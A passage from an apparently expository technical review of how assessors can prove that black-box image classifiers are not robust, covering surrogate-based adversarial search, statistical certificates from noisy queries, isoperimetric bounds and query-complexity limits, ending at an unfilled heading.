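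For ordinary 8-bit pictures, the margin and the slope limit are unnecessary. Two different 8-bit pictures are at least 1/255 apart. After 345 rounds with t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, the region is narrower than that, so it contains only one picture, the previous failure. If the surrogate gives that picture the same label as the black box and the attack still "succeeds", the black box must have mislabelled it. This limits the search to 345 rounds for any network, however steep, simply because the Attack assumption has become a statement about the black box.

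The limit is also difficult to contradict by experiment. Suppose an assessor believes that γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, but the black box gives no wrong label in 100 rounds, while every surrogate fits its data and every attack on a surrogate succeeds. This does not refute the lemma, because γ must have been above 2.1 for the last attack to change the surrogate's label within 0.0462 of a point that the surrogate labelled correctly with a clear margin.

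Before the March paper, Pautov (2025) had raised the problem of such assumptions in *Доказательства в машинном обучении* ("Proofs in Machine Learning"), a lecture on the 2024 method among other topics. Among the problems of proofs in this field, the lecture put first whether their assumptions can be met. It listed the surrogate's capacity to learn, bounded gradients, and the possibility of attacking every surrogate. Chistyakova and Pautov describe Fit and Attack as verifiable in practice, and suggest that a suitable architecture and training can achieve both together. An assessor can check both in each round as it happens, but a check in round 5 doesn't show that they will hold in round 20. By the argument above, they can't both hold indefinitely on a model that is robust at x. Their paper names weakening the Attack assumption as future work.

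A failed run is therefore no evidence of robustness. The surrogate may have fitted badly, three attack steps may have been too few, the region may have narrowed to the wrong place, or the queries may have run out. In experiments by Lukyanov and colleagues, a search against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with five initial training points and five attacks per round, reached its maximum number of rounds without finding an adversarial example. With ten of each and the same kinds of model, the search found one after 32.8 queries on average.

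The lemma does have one practical use, which is deciding when to stop a run. If an assessor knows γ for the surrogate and has checked the fit, they can use the formula to calculate when further rounds become useless because the attack on the surrogate is bound to fail. It then makes sense to restart from a different point or with a larger t.

### The revised theorem of May 2026

In slides for a talk on 13 May 2026, which appear to be the latest public version of the guarantee, Pautov replaced the lemma with a theorem. It assumes outright that adversarial examples exist in the contracted regions, both for the surrogate and for the black box. It makes three further assumptions:

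- The difference between the surrogate's scores and the black box's scores has a slope limit, again written γ.
- In some sufficiently late earlier round, the search visited a "good" point, where the newest surrogate's scores differ from the black box's by at most E/2.
- Every attack finds an input where the surrogate's wrong class leads all others by at least 2E.

The search then finds an adversarial example for the black box within k̃ + 1 rounds, where

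k̃ = ⌈ ln(E(1 − t)/(2γδ)) / ln t ⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up.

The formula fits the following argument. After round k, the remaining steps together cover at most t^k × δ/(1 − t), the sum of a geometric series. Once this total is no more than E/(2γ), the difference between the two models can grow by at most E/2 between the good point and the newest one. Their scores at the newest point then differ by at most E. Since the surrogate's top class leads by 2E, the black box must have the same top class, apart from exact ties.

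This improves on the lemma in two ways. The surrogate has to match the black box closely at only one late point, whereas the lemma requires a clear margin at every training point. The conclusion also concerns the newest point, which the algorithm tests before stopping, so it can't overlook the witness.

However, γ now depends on the black box's own slopes, which an outsider cannot bound with any finite number of queries. The theorem is also difficult to apply to the black box as the slides define it, a model that returns only a class number (a hard label). That number jumps at the boundary between classes, so it has no slope limit there.

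The limit is also longer. The table below compares the two formulas for t = 0.99 and ε = E = 0.1. The comparison is only rough, because the two margins refer to different points and γ means something different in each formula.

| γ | March lemma, δ = 0.125 | March lemma, δ = 0.250 | May theorem, δ = 0.125 | May theorem, δ = 0.250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 rounds | 92 rounds | 551 rounds | 620 rounds |
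| 10 | 252 rounds | 321 rounds | 780 rounds | 849 rounds |

The theorem assumes that adversarial examples exist, which Pautov lists among the limitations of the method. This assumption is stronger than it may appear, because the theorem requires an adversarial example in every region the search moves to, including the very small ones near the end. A model can fail to be robust at x because of one small pocket of errors, while the search shrinks its region around a point somewhere else.

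With this assumption, the theorem concerns how soon a search will find an error already known to be within reach. It no longer addresses how to guarantee that a given model is not robust. The proof of non-robustness still comes from running the search and finding a witness.

### What the experiments found

Chistyakova and Pautov tested the search on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with both hard and soft labels, for a total of eight settings. In each setting they drew 100 test pictures that the model classified correctly, and the search changed the label of every one. The table gives the mean ℓ∞ distance from the original pictures and the rival method that came closest.

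| Setting | Contract and Conquer | Closest rival | Rival's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, hard labels | 0.153 | GeoDA, 0.180 | 100% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B, hard labels | 0.165 | GeoDA, 0.190 | 100% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, soft labels | 0.122 | Square Attack, 0.250 | 98% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B, soft labels | 0.144 | Square Attack, 0.250 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, hard labels | 0.061 | GeoDA, 0.071 | 96% |
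| CIFAR-10, ViT-B, hard labels | 0.070 | GeoDA, 0.071 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, soft labels | 0.056 | Square Attack, 0.250 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B, soft labels | 0.050 | Square Attack, 0.250 | 85% |

These are good results for so few queries. With hard labels, Contract and Conquer's advantage is more in distance than in success rate. All the rival methods tested against ResNet-50 on ImageNet also reached 100% success, though without any guarantee, and on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, GeoDA's distances are nearly equal to Contract and Conquer's. In the ℓ2 norm, two methods designed for transformers found closer examples than Contract and Conquer on ViT-B. One of them, PAR, succeeded on every ImageNet picture with a mean ℓ2 distance of 38.8 and 322 queries, compared with 49.3 and 489 for Contract and Conquer.

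Square Attack's success rates, especially the 26% on ViT-B, are more informative than the gap in distance. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed the attack as a random search that uses the model's scores. In these tests, its examples all lay 0.250 from the originals, which suggests that it used the whole distance it was allowed and did not minimize it.

The theory cannot account for the perfect score, although Pautov's slides describe it as "guaranteed by theory". With t = 0.99, δ = 0.250 and twenty rounds, the May theorem would apply only if γ were below about 0.012, even if the surrogate were completely certain of its wrong answers. The scores of the surrogate and the black box would have to rise and fall almost exactly together throughout the region. The perfect score is an experimental result about how well adversarial examples transferred from these surrogates. It is also unclear how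 much the contraction contributed, because the experiments include no run without it. Over twenty rounds, the factor t by itself reduces the permitted step by only 18%.

Some of the reported settings are inconsistent. The March paper by Chistyakova and Pautov gives an initial radius of 0.125, but in three of the four ImageNet settings the average distance from the original is higher, which is impossible if every example lies within that radius. The May slides repeat the March results but give a radius of 0.250, which is consistent with them. The paper also lists a radius of 32/255 (about 0.125) for Square Attack, although that attack's examples lay at 0.250. A difference in units is an unlikely explanation, because SparseRS, which recolours a limited number of pixels without restricting how much each one changes, has a mean distance of 0.994, about what one would expect on a scale from 0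 to 1.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, the search used an average of 291 queries from a budget of 300. An initial training set of 300 would have used up that budget before the first attack, so the training set was presumably smaller there, but the paper reports only the size of 300. The averages also don't show how soon the search found its first witness, because it uses leftover queries to find closer examples.

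The radii of 0.125 and 0.250 are about 8 and 16 times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and about 4 and 8 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Whether changes that large make a fair test depends on the claim an assessor wants to refute. Most of these examples would not refute a claim of robustness at the usual radius. On ImageNet with hard labels and ResNet-50, the distances had a mean of 0.153 and a standard deviation of 0.080, so at most about a quarter of the 100 examples can lie within 4/255.

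Both targets were also ordinary models without special defences, and none of the eight settings includes a model trained to be robust. An assessor would have more use for a guaranteed search on such a model.

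## Can random queries prove non-robustness statistically?

The limit on Contract and Conquer holds only if every surrogate meets conditions that an assessor can't check in advance. Statistical proofs don't need a surrogate. The assessor makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, sends them to the model and counts the wrong labels. If the noise samples are independent and the model doesn't change, the count supports a conclusion about how often the model mislabels the picture across the whole noise distribution, with a known risk of error.

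Researchers have concluded from random queries that a model mislabels most of the inputs in a noisy region, or that most noisy copies of a picture have an error close by, even if nobody has found it. Both arguments are sound, but neither has so far shown that a clean picture has an adversarial example within a commonly used radius.

### A distribution of inputs that the model gets wrong

Hong and colleagues use Gaussian noise, which gives every value in the picture its own normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. They look for an altered picture x′, the centre of the noise, for which

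P[T(x′ + noise) ≠ y] ≥ p,

where y is the correct label of the original picture x, and p is a share that the assessor chooses, such as 90%.

The assessor counts the model's errors on n noisy copies of x′, which requires only hard labels, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count. If the model mislabels all 50 of 50 copies, the lower bound, p_adv, is 0.942 at 95% confidence.

Even if every copy fails, the number of draws limits how high the bound can go. Hong and colleagues set α, the accepted risk of error, at 0.001, so the bound from 50 draws cannot exceed 0.871. For p = 90% they used 500 or 1,000 draws per estimate, which raises the maximum to 0.986 or 0.993. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives a randomized version of the bound that is never lower than the ordinary one and improves on it most when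 the true probability is close to 1. But it depends on an extra random number, so two assessors with the same count could report different bounds.

Hong and colleagues find a first centre in two main ways. The first uses a feature extractor, a network trained on other data that turns a picture into a list of features. They change x to move its features as far as possible from the original ones, then test noisy copies of the result on the black-box model. If the model mislabels too few copies, they allow a larger change. The second way starts from pictures of random static. Once the model mislabels enough noisy copies of one picture, a binary search moves from it in a straight line towards x, keeping each midpoint for which the model still mislabels enough noisy copies.

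### How far the centre can move without new queries

The first centre is often far from x, so Hong and colleagues then shift it closer. Their theorem gives a distance over which the guarantee survives without further queries. For Gaussian noise, the model still mislabels at least a share p of the noisy inputs after the centre moves by a vector s, provided that

‖s‖₂ ≤ σ[Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p)].

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all regions where the model could err that capture a share p_adv of the noise, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat border) loses the most noise when the centre moves straight towards that border. Along the direction of movement, the noise has a one-dimensional normal distribution, so the border starts σΦ⁻¹(p_adv) from the centre. The move brings the centre ‖s‖₂ closer to the border, which reduces the share of noise in the half-space to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − ‖s‖₂/σ).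 Requiring this share to be at least p gives the formula.

With 50 errors out of 50 and σ = 0.25, the border is at least 1.57σ from the centre, or about 0.39. To keep 90% of the noise on the wrong side, the centre must stay 1.28σ from the border, or about 0.32, so it can move about 0.07. Cohen and colleagues used the same geometry to show that a smoothed model keeps its label when the input moves, and Hong and colleagues adapted it to show that wrong answers persist.

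At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, each permitted step moves the centre by at most about 0.30, even if the model mislabels all 1,000 copies. The algorithm then draws a new batch at the new position and calculates the next step, for up to 72 steps. The theorem makes this search safer and more orderly, but an assessor could instead move the centre by guesswork, and a test at the final position would prove just as much.

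### What the experiments certified

Hong and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. With p = 90%, they report these averages for three noise levels, with all distances in the ℓ2 norm:

| Data and noise | Distance of noisy samples from x | Distance of centre from x | Inputs certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.10 | 7.39 | 3.96 | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 12.95 | 2.34 | 91.2% |
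| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 19.41 | 0.43 | 90.0% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.10 | 41.80 | 16.78 | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 87.47 | 16.78 | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 135.47 | 2.27 | 100.0% |

At σ = 0.25, the method certified 91.2% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 99.6% of ImageNet inputs. The distances are also high, but most of the distance is noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 0.25 × √3,072 = 13.9. The reported average is slightly lower, presumably because keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 cuts off some of the noise. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the shift of the centre, so their squared lengths roughly add up, and the shift accounts for only 3 to 4% of the squared distance on either dataset.

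None of this applies to a claim of robustness at the usual radius. For CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm that radius is 0.5, and at σ = 0.25 even the centre is nearly five times as far away. In the ℓ∞ norm the usual radius is 8/255. Noise of this strength keeps only about one value in ten within 8/255 of its original, so the chance that all 3,072 values stay within it is about 10^-3,000.

The proof therefore partly demonstrates fragility to heavy noise. At σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10, the centre moved only 0.43 on average, and the method certified 90.0% of inputs. A model that labelled every very noisy picture "frog" would produce nearly the same result. Even with no shift of the centre, it would mislabel all noisy copies of pictures from the other nine classes, which make up 90% of the collection.

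Heavy noise can also destroy the information that identifies a picture. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise at σ = 0.25. The network labelled only 62.2% of new pictures correctly under the same noise, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean pictures. Hong and colleagues may therefore have certified some errors on pictures that no model could label reliably.

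Much weaker noise could produce a certificate at a commonly used radius. If the model mislabels at least 90% of the noisy samples, and more than 10% of the samples lie within the radius, some mislabelled samples must lie within it. With σ = 0.005, CIFAR-10 noise has a length of about 0.28. A centre 0.40 from x would then put more than 99% of the samples within 0.5 of x, so at least 89% of all samples would be adversarial examples at that radius. The weakest noise Hong and colleagues used, σ = 0.025, has a length of 1.4, well above 0.5.

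They used this weaker noise, with p set at 10%, against a CIFAR-10 model that its developers had trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. Starting from random static, the method reduced accuracy from 59.2% to zero with 461 queries per picture, but at an average distance of 8.18. HopSkipJump, the ordinary hard-label attack described earlier, reduced accuracy to 5.1% at an average distance of 3.53, using 1,332 queries. With p at 10%, nine samples in ten may still receive the right label, so the assessor would need further queries to find a witness.

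*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares a newer attack, DPAttack, with the certifiable attack on ImageNet. It acknowledges that the certifiable attack has a guaranteed probability of success, but recommends DPAttack for finding individual adversarial examples with few queries. An assessor who needs only one adversarial example to prove non-robustness has little reason to use the extra queries needed to find a whole distribution of them.

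### Do repeated estimates keep the stated confidence?

The search tests many centres before selecting one. At σ = 0.25, Hong and colleagues needed an average of 14.35 estimates per CIFAR-10 picture and 17.02 per ImageNet picture. At 500 or 1,000 queries per estimate, that is roughly 7,000 to 17,000 queries per picture, compared with about 500 for Contract and Conquer.

Their proof treats each shift as an independent certification and states the confidence for only one. It doesn't correct for the number of attempts, although each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an assessor uses 50 draws at 95% confidence to certify an error rate of at least 90%, which requires at least 49 errors. A centre whose true rate is just below 90% will pass about 3.4% of the time. After 14 such centres, the chance that at least one has passed is about 38%.

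The published results are affected much less because Hong and colleagues used a strict α of 0.001. Multiplying α by the average number of estimates puts the risk of a wrong certificate at no more than about 1.4% for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1.7% for an ImageNet picture. These limits are well above the nominal 0.1%, but most of the certificates should still be correct. The limit rises to 15.7% for a picture that needed all 157 permitted attempts (85 to find a centre and 72 to shift it).

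An assessor can correct for this in advance by dividing the risk among the permitted attempts. With 157 attempts and a total risk of 0.001, each estimate must use a risk of about 0.0000064. If the model mislabels all 1,000 copies, the bound falls only slightly, from 0.993 to 0.988.

Drawing a fresh final sample is simpler. The assessor finishes the search, fixes x′ and σ, and then draws new noise. Because this noise played no part in choosing x′ and σ, the Clopper–Pearson bound holds at its stated confidence, however many centres the search tried. If the model mislabels 930 of 1,000 new noisy copies of x′, the assessor can report, at 95% confidence, that it mislabels such copies with probability at least 0.915. When the search has already made 14 to 17 estimates of that size, one more adds only 6 to 7% to the number of queries.

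Certified robustness already works this way. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes how Cohen and colleagues use a first, smaller sample to choose which label to certify, and then calculate the bound. The method in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) likewise ends by drawing a separate round of samples for the certificate.

The final sample works only if the assessor doesn't draw again after a disappointing count, which would bring back the original problem. Voráček points out that someone who has used all of α on one test has none left for another, even if a few more draws would settle the matter. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving a bound after every draw, with all the bounds valid together. The assessor can then keep drawing and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

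*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies both corrections to a related problem: testing whether a model still gives the same labels after software has converted it to run faster. The procedure either divides the risk among planned checkpoints or uses a confidence sequence, and it may return "no verdict" if the evidence is too weak. An assessor could run the final sample this way. With ten checkpoints, one after every 100 draws, each would use a risk of 0.5% instead of 5%. If the model mislabelled the first 100 copies, the bound would already be 0.948, and the assessor could stop.

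However, a confidence sequence covers repeated looks at one distribution. Moving the centre changes the distribution, and Li and colleagues require a new pool of samples each time. An assessor who wants to try several centres and stop early must allow for both.

### Errors that must exist although nobody has found them

Random queries can also show that most noisy pictures are close to a picture the model mislabels, even when the model labels nearly all the noisy pictures correctly. Ford and colleagues derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem in geometry.

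Let μ be the probability that the model mislabels a picture x after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to it. Given μ, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on the probability that the noisy picture lies within a given distance of an error. For σ = 1, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states that if a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then the points within a distance r of the set have a total probability of at least Φ(a + r). A half-space attains this minimum exactly.

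The set here is the errors, so a = Φ⁻¹(μ), which is negative when μ is below one half. Choosing r = −Φ⁻¹(μ) makes a + r equal to zero, and Φ(0) is one half. Rescaling to noise of any strength multiplies the distance by σ. At least half of the noisy pictures therefore lie within

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error in the ℓ2 norm. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

Suppose an assessor sends 1,000 noisy copies of a picture with σ = 0.1, and the model mislabels 10. The observed error rate is 1%, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true rate is 0.54% at 95% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.0054) is about −2.55, at least half of all noisy copies lie within about 2.55σ, or 0.255, of an error. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a length of about 5.5, so a noisy copy is typically more than 20 times closer to an error than to the clean picture.

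The general form of the inequality gives a stronger result at the usual radius of 0.5, which is 5σ. At least Φ(5 − 2.55), or about 99.3%, of the noisy copies have an error within that radius. Only about 1% of the copies are errors themselves, so the model labels the great majority correctly but not robustly.

Even with one error in 1,000 queries, which gives a lower bound on μ of only 0.005%, half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.39 of an error, and about 87% within 0.5. A model's error rate at σ = 0.1 could not exceed about 3 in 10 million if half of the noisy copies were to be robust at 0.5.

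Ford and colleagues also checked how close real models come to the theoretical limit. For each test picture, they took 1,000 noisy copies and used gradients to search for the error nearest each copy. In all five models they examined, the median distance was close to the limit. The formula therefore gives a fair estimate of how far away the errors are, as well as an upper bound on that distance.

### Why the proof does not reach the clean picture

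The theorem describes typical noisy pictures, and the clean picture is not typical of them, so the theorem doesn't show that the clean picture also has an error within 0.25. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from x, and the chance that one falls within 5 is less than one in ten trillion.

A model could be correct everywhere within a distance of 5 from the clean picture x and make all its errors further out. Random queries would almost never land within that distance, so the assessor could still see the same 10 errors in 1,000. Most noisy copies would have an error within 0.25, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture itself would be robust at ten times the customary radius. The test's best evidence against the clean picture's robustness is the 10 errors, which are witnesses at a distance of about 5.5.

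If the model were linear, with a flat border between right and wrong labels, the formula would also give the exact distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produced 1% errors with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find, and found that neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly follow the same relationship as a linear model.

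The linear formula can be badly wrong for a single picture. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula therefore predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

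Li and colleagues provide more recent evidence against using noise tests to judge individual pictures. For each picture, they measured how much random noise the compiled model could tolerate with an error rate of at most 1%, and compared this with the size of change an attack needed. The correlation was 0.85 or 0.93, depending on the conversion software, for a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), but −0.01 or 0.05 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues plotted medians for groups of 50 pictures, which may hide variation between individual pictures. They also used different noise and models, so the two results don't directly conflict.

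Noise tests can even rank two models in the wrong order. Ford and colleagues examined an MNIST model trained on adversarial examples, which was more robust to small deliberate changes than an ordinary model. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the adversarially trained model labelled 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary model.

### What an assessor could hand over

The table compares the two statistical proofs with a single witness. In all three cases, the assessor also assumes that the change has not altered the picture's true label.

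| | Single witness | Misclassified distribution | Isoperimetric argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The model mislabels one input within the radius | The model mislabels at least a share p of noisy inputs around x′ | At least half of the noisy copies of x lie within a known distance of an error |
| What it assumes | Nothing further | Independent draws, an unchanged model, and a correction for repeated tests | The same, with Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance |
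| Risk of a false conclusion | None | At most α | At most α |
| What the assessor hands over | x, x′ and the radius | x, x′, σ and the count from a final sample | x, σ and the count of errors |
| How the provider checks it | One or two queries | A new random sample | A new random sample |

The provider doesn't have to trust the assessor's draws in either statistical proof. It can generate its own noise at the stated x′ and σ, and if the certificate is right, at least about 90% of the noisy copies will fail too. The new sample also removes any doubt raised by how many centres the assessor tried first. The provider can check the isoperimetric argument the same way, but it may reasonably ask to see one of the nearby errors, which the assessor would have to search for separately.

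Both statistical proofs assume that the model stays the same during the test. Li and colleagues checked for a milder violation of this assumption, in which an input's label depends on the other inputs in its batch. Reordering or replacing the other inputs never changed a label. Processing inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions in one setting and 1 of 25,600 in another. Changes this rare wouldn't matter for a 90% certificate, but they could matter for an isoperimetric argument that rests on a single error.

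A low error count on random queries does not prove that a model is robust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify that a language model acting as a safety filter rarely misses malicious requests. The guarantee applies only to independent samples from the stated distribution, and the paper excludes attackers who adapt their requests to the filter. Similarly, a provider could show that its image classifier almost never fails under random noise, yet an assessor could still find an adversarial example for every picture.

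A misclassified distribution is most useful against a provider that relies on randomized smoothing. A smoothed model returns the label that the underlying model gives most often to noisy copies of the input, so its answer at x′ depends on the same probabilities that the certificate describes. On CIFAR-10, if the underlying model mislabels at least 90% of the noisy copies, the correct label has at most 10%, and at least one of the nine wrong labels has at least 10%. Apart from an exact tie, the smoothed model therefore misclassifies x′ itself. This doesn't follow on ImageNet, where the correct label could still be the most common with 10% if the wrong answers were spread over many classes.

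Hong and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from a test of this kind. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on noise with σ = 0.25 and certified wrong answers for 87.2% of inputs. They infer that randomized smoothing could certify the robustness of at most 12.8%. But the centres were on average 11.84 away from the original inputs. With σ = 0.25 and the usual 100,000 samples at α = 0.001, smoothing can't certify a radius above about 0.95, so a wrong answer at a distance of 11.84 doesn't contradict its certificate.

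The isoperimetric argument can refute a provider's robustness claim only if the claim covers noisy pictures as well as clean ones. For example, a provider might claim that its model is robust on grainy pictures from a cheap camera. If Gaussian noise is a fair description of the grain, ten errors in 1,000 queries on noisy versions of one picture would count against the claim, because they would show that almost none of that picture's noisy versions are robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

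## How many queries are needed, and what does a failed search show?

Ten wrong answers in 1,000 noisy queries give an assessor something definite to report. If all 1,000 answers are right, it is much less clear what the assessor has learned, or how many more queries would settle whether the model is robust. That depends on what the assessor already knows about the model. Five queries per input are enough for one very simple kind of model, but no number is enough if the assessor knows nothing about the model.

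### A formal model of black-box certification

Ashtiani and colleagues formally defined this problem. A certifier draws inputs at random from a user's population, knows their correct labels, and may send a limited number of queries to a hard-label model. The certifier must estimate the model's robust loss (1 minus its robust accuracy).

A class of models is certifiable if, for any accuracy e and any risk of error α, some fixed number of inputs and queries is enough to ensure that

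P[ |estimate − robust loss| ≤ e ] ≥ 1 − α.

The certifier must set both numbers in advance, and they must work for every model in the class and every population. The certifier knows the class but not which of its models is behind the interface.

If the certifier can tell whether the model is robust at each input drawn, 738 inputs are enough to estimate the share of inputs at which it is robust. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, that estimate is within five percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Determining whether the model is robust at a given input is harder than drawing enough inputs.

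A simple classifier divides the plane with a straight line and gives each side its own label. In the ℓ1 norm, which measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, the points within a distance of 1 from an input form a diamond. A straight line that cuts off any part of a diamond cuts off at least one of its four corners. The certifier therefore queries the input and the four corners, and if all five labels are correct, the diamond contains no adversarial example. For 738 inputs, that takes 3,690 queries.

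In the ℓ2 norm, the diamond becomes a disc, which has no corners, and the same class of classifiers is no longer certifiable. To prove this, Ashtiani and colleagues imagined an opponent who answers the queries without choosing a line in advance. They showed that the opponent can always keep its answers consistent with at least one line that cuts the disc and at least one that misses it. Once the certifier reaches a conclusion, the opponent picks the line that makes it wrong. The proof covers only certifiers that make no random choices, and they left those that do to future work.

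This result limits proofs of failure less than proofs of robustness. If the line cuts a sliver from the disc, an assessor who keeps querying points closer and closer together will eventually hit the sliver, and that point is a witness, though nobody can know in advance how many queries this will take. If the line misses the disc, the assessor can keep querying forever without being able to prove that it does.

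Only lines that pass extremely close to the edge of the disc cause the trouble, so Ashtiani and colleagues also defined a tolerant version with a second, outer disc of radius 1 + γ. (Here γ is the extra radius, not a slope.) If the only adversarial examples for an input lie between the two edges, the certifier may count that input either way. The certifier then only needs to query the corners of a regular polygon that contains the inner disc and fits inside the outer one. A line that cuts the inner disc cuts off at least one corner, and any corner with the wrong label is a witness at radius 1 + γ. The number of corners grows in proportion to 1/√γ, so an extra radius of 1% takes 23 corners and an extra radius of 0.01% takes 223.

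Tolerance does not help with the single-point classifiers described earlier, which label one point differently from all the others. If the certifier has not queried that point, it cannot determine whether the point lies inside the inner disc or outside the outer one. A class can therefore be impossible to certify even if it is easy to learn. This one has a VC dimension (learning theory's usual measure of complexity) of 1, the lowest possible value for a class with more than one member.

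### Witness sets and attackers who plan ahead

The diamond's centre and four corners form what Ashtiani and colleagues call a witness set. A witness set for an input x is a fixed list of points whose labels determine, for every model in a given class, whether any point within the radius gets a different label from x. The class is certifiable if every input has a witness set of limited size.

Despite its name, a witness set need not contain a witness. Suppose an assessor has copies of the only two models a provider might ship, and knows a picture for which their outputs differ. One query with that picture identifies the provider's model, even if the picture is far from x, and the assessor can then study the matching copy. Any conclusion about the provider's model depends on the assumption that there is no third model.

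A non-adaptive attacker chooses all their queries before seeing any answers. If such an attacker is also perfect, meaning that they find an adversarial example for every input that has one, then their queries form a witness set, because the labels on those queries determine whether the attack succeeds, and it fails only when no adversarial example exists. A failed search by any perfect attacker therefore proves robustness, but none of the practical searches described so far is perfect.

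Practical searches usually choose each query based on earlier answers, which can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. For a linear classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 3,072 values, into two classes, the ℓ∞ region around a picture is a cube with 2^3072 corners, a 925-digit number. But an assessor who has found a point on the border between the classes can change one value at a time and see which way each change pushes the label. After about 3,100 queries, the assessor knows which corner lies furthest toward the other class, apart from values with almost no influence, and needs to test only that one. This shortcut works because the assessor knows that the border is flat.

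Ashtiani and colleagues also proved that, for certain classes of model, learning a robust model takes little more data than ordinary learning if a perfect attacker needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the radius. The result assumes that the class contains a perfectly robust model. Under the same conditions, if robust learning needs far more data, no such attacker exists. The kinds of model that are hardest to make robust may therefore also be the hardest to search thoroughly.

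### What a limit on slopes buys

An assessor may know a limit on how steeply a neural network's scores can change. Suppose that no score changes by more than 10 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and that soft labels show the correct class leading by 0.2 at every point the assessor queries. By the Lipschitz bound introduced earlier, each query then rules out errors within a distance of 0.2/(2 × 10) = 0.01 from the queried point.

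A region with a radius of 8/255 is about 0.063 wide along each coordinate. Each query clears a width of 0.02, so the assessor needs four points per coordinate. That makes 16 queries for an input with two values and about a million for an input with ten. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so it needs 4^3072 queries, a number with 1,850 digits. No arrangement of points would need fewer, because the region contains 4^3072 points so far apart that no query can clear two of them. Trying every 8-bit picture in the region would take 17^3072 queries, a number with 3,780 digits. The slope limit roughly halves the number of digits, but the search remains impossible.

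The number of queries also doesn't fall gradually as models get flatter. For inputs of this size, either one query is enough to certify the picture or there are far too many points to search. With a slope limit of 3, one query at the original picture certifies the whole region, but with a limit of 4, the assessor needs two points per coordinate, or 2^3072 queries in total.

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes a search that follows this principle. It treats the search as a game in which one player picks a visually prominent feature of the picture and the other raises or lowers pixel values in that feature by a fixed amount τ. The reachable pictures form a grid with spacing τ. The search spends most of its time on moves that have worked well so far, but if it runs to the end, it finds the closest adversarial example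 on the grid. If a correct label on any grid picture guarantees that there are no errors within τ/2 of it, and a complete search finds no error, then the whole region is free of adversarial examples.

The guarantee as Wicker and colleagues state it has two weaknesses. First, it uses ℓ1 distance, and diamonds of radius τ/2 around the grid points leave gaps because the centre of a grid square is τ from each corner. In the ℓ∞ norm the diamonds become cubes that fit together, which meets the condition that Wicker and colleagues set for using other norms. Second, their formula for τ relies on the smallest change in confidence that accompanies any change of class. For a network with continuous scores this minimum is zero, because two inputs on either side of a class border can have almost identical scores. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum from training and test pictures, which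 produces a positive number but no guarantee. An assessor can avoid this problem by reading the lead at each grid point, as in the example above.

Nobody can complete the search. Wicker and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000^20 game states for a CIFAR-10 picture and 50,000^100 for an ImageNet picture. In practice, their program stops after a set number of rounds without improvement, and the guarantee no longer applies. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites a successor by Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) that aims for approximate verification with provable guarantees.

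The game found witnesses quickly. Wicker and colleagues tried it on a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard pictures. The search changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in a picture, and took 0.3 seconds per picture. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network call a red light green with 90% confidence.

### Lower bounds on an attacker's queries

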